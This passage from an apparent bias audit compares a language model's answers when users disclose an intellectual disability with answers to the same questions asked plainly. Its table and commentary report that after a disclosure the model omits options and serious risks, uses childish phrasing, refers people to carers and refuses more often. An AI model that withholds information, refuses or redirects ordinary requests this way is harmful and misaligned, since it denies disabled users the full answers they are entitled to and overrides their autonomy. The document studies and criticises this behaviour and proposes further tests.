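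| Measure | Question alone | Neutral sentence | Disability mentioned | Easy words requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options included | 91% | 90% | 68% | 87% |
| Serious risks included | 88% | 89% | 70% | 85% |
| Bad news stated clearly | 94% | 93% | 75% | 92% |
| Swearing kept or mentioned | 80% | 82% | 35% | 76% |
| Answers with childish phrases | 2% | 3% | 19% | 4% |
| Answers that send the person to a carer | 3% | 3% | 28% | 4% |
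| Refusals | 1% | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| Average reading grade | 9.2 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

The neutral sentence made almost no difference, so the model is probably reacting to the disability and not to personal information in general. The answers in the last two columns are about equally easy to read, but those written after the disclosure contain 68% of the options instead of 87%. The model can write easy answers without leaving out so much, so the need for simplicity doesn't justify the omissions.

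The lower reading grade after a disclosure is not necessarily a fault. The developer should show both kinds of answer to people with intellectual disabilities and ask which they would want first. If they disagree, the model can answer the question as asked and offer an easier version.

The refusals need to be broken down by question, because three questions could account for all 12 refusals in 200 answers (a rate of 6%). If those questions are about medicines, the developer may only need to correct one safety rule. Referrals to carers need the same breakdown, because they are most harmful when someone is asking how to complain about a carer or move out.

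The developer should then repeat the audit with descriptions of needs, such as "I find long words hard", because people often describe their needs this way. As a final test, the developer can mention the disability in one conversation, start another about renewing a passport, and check whether that mention affects the answer.
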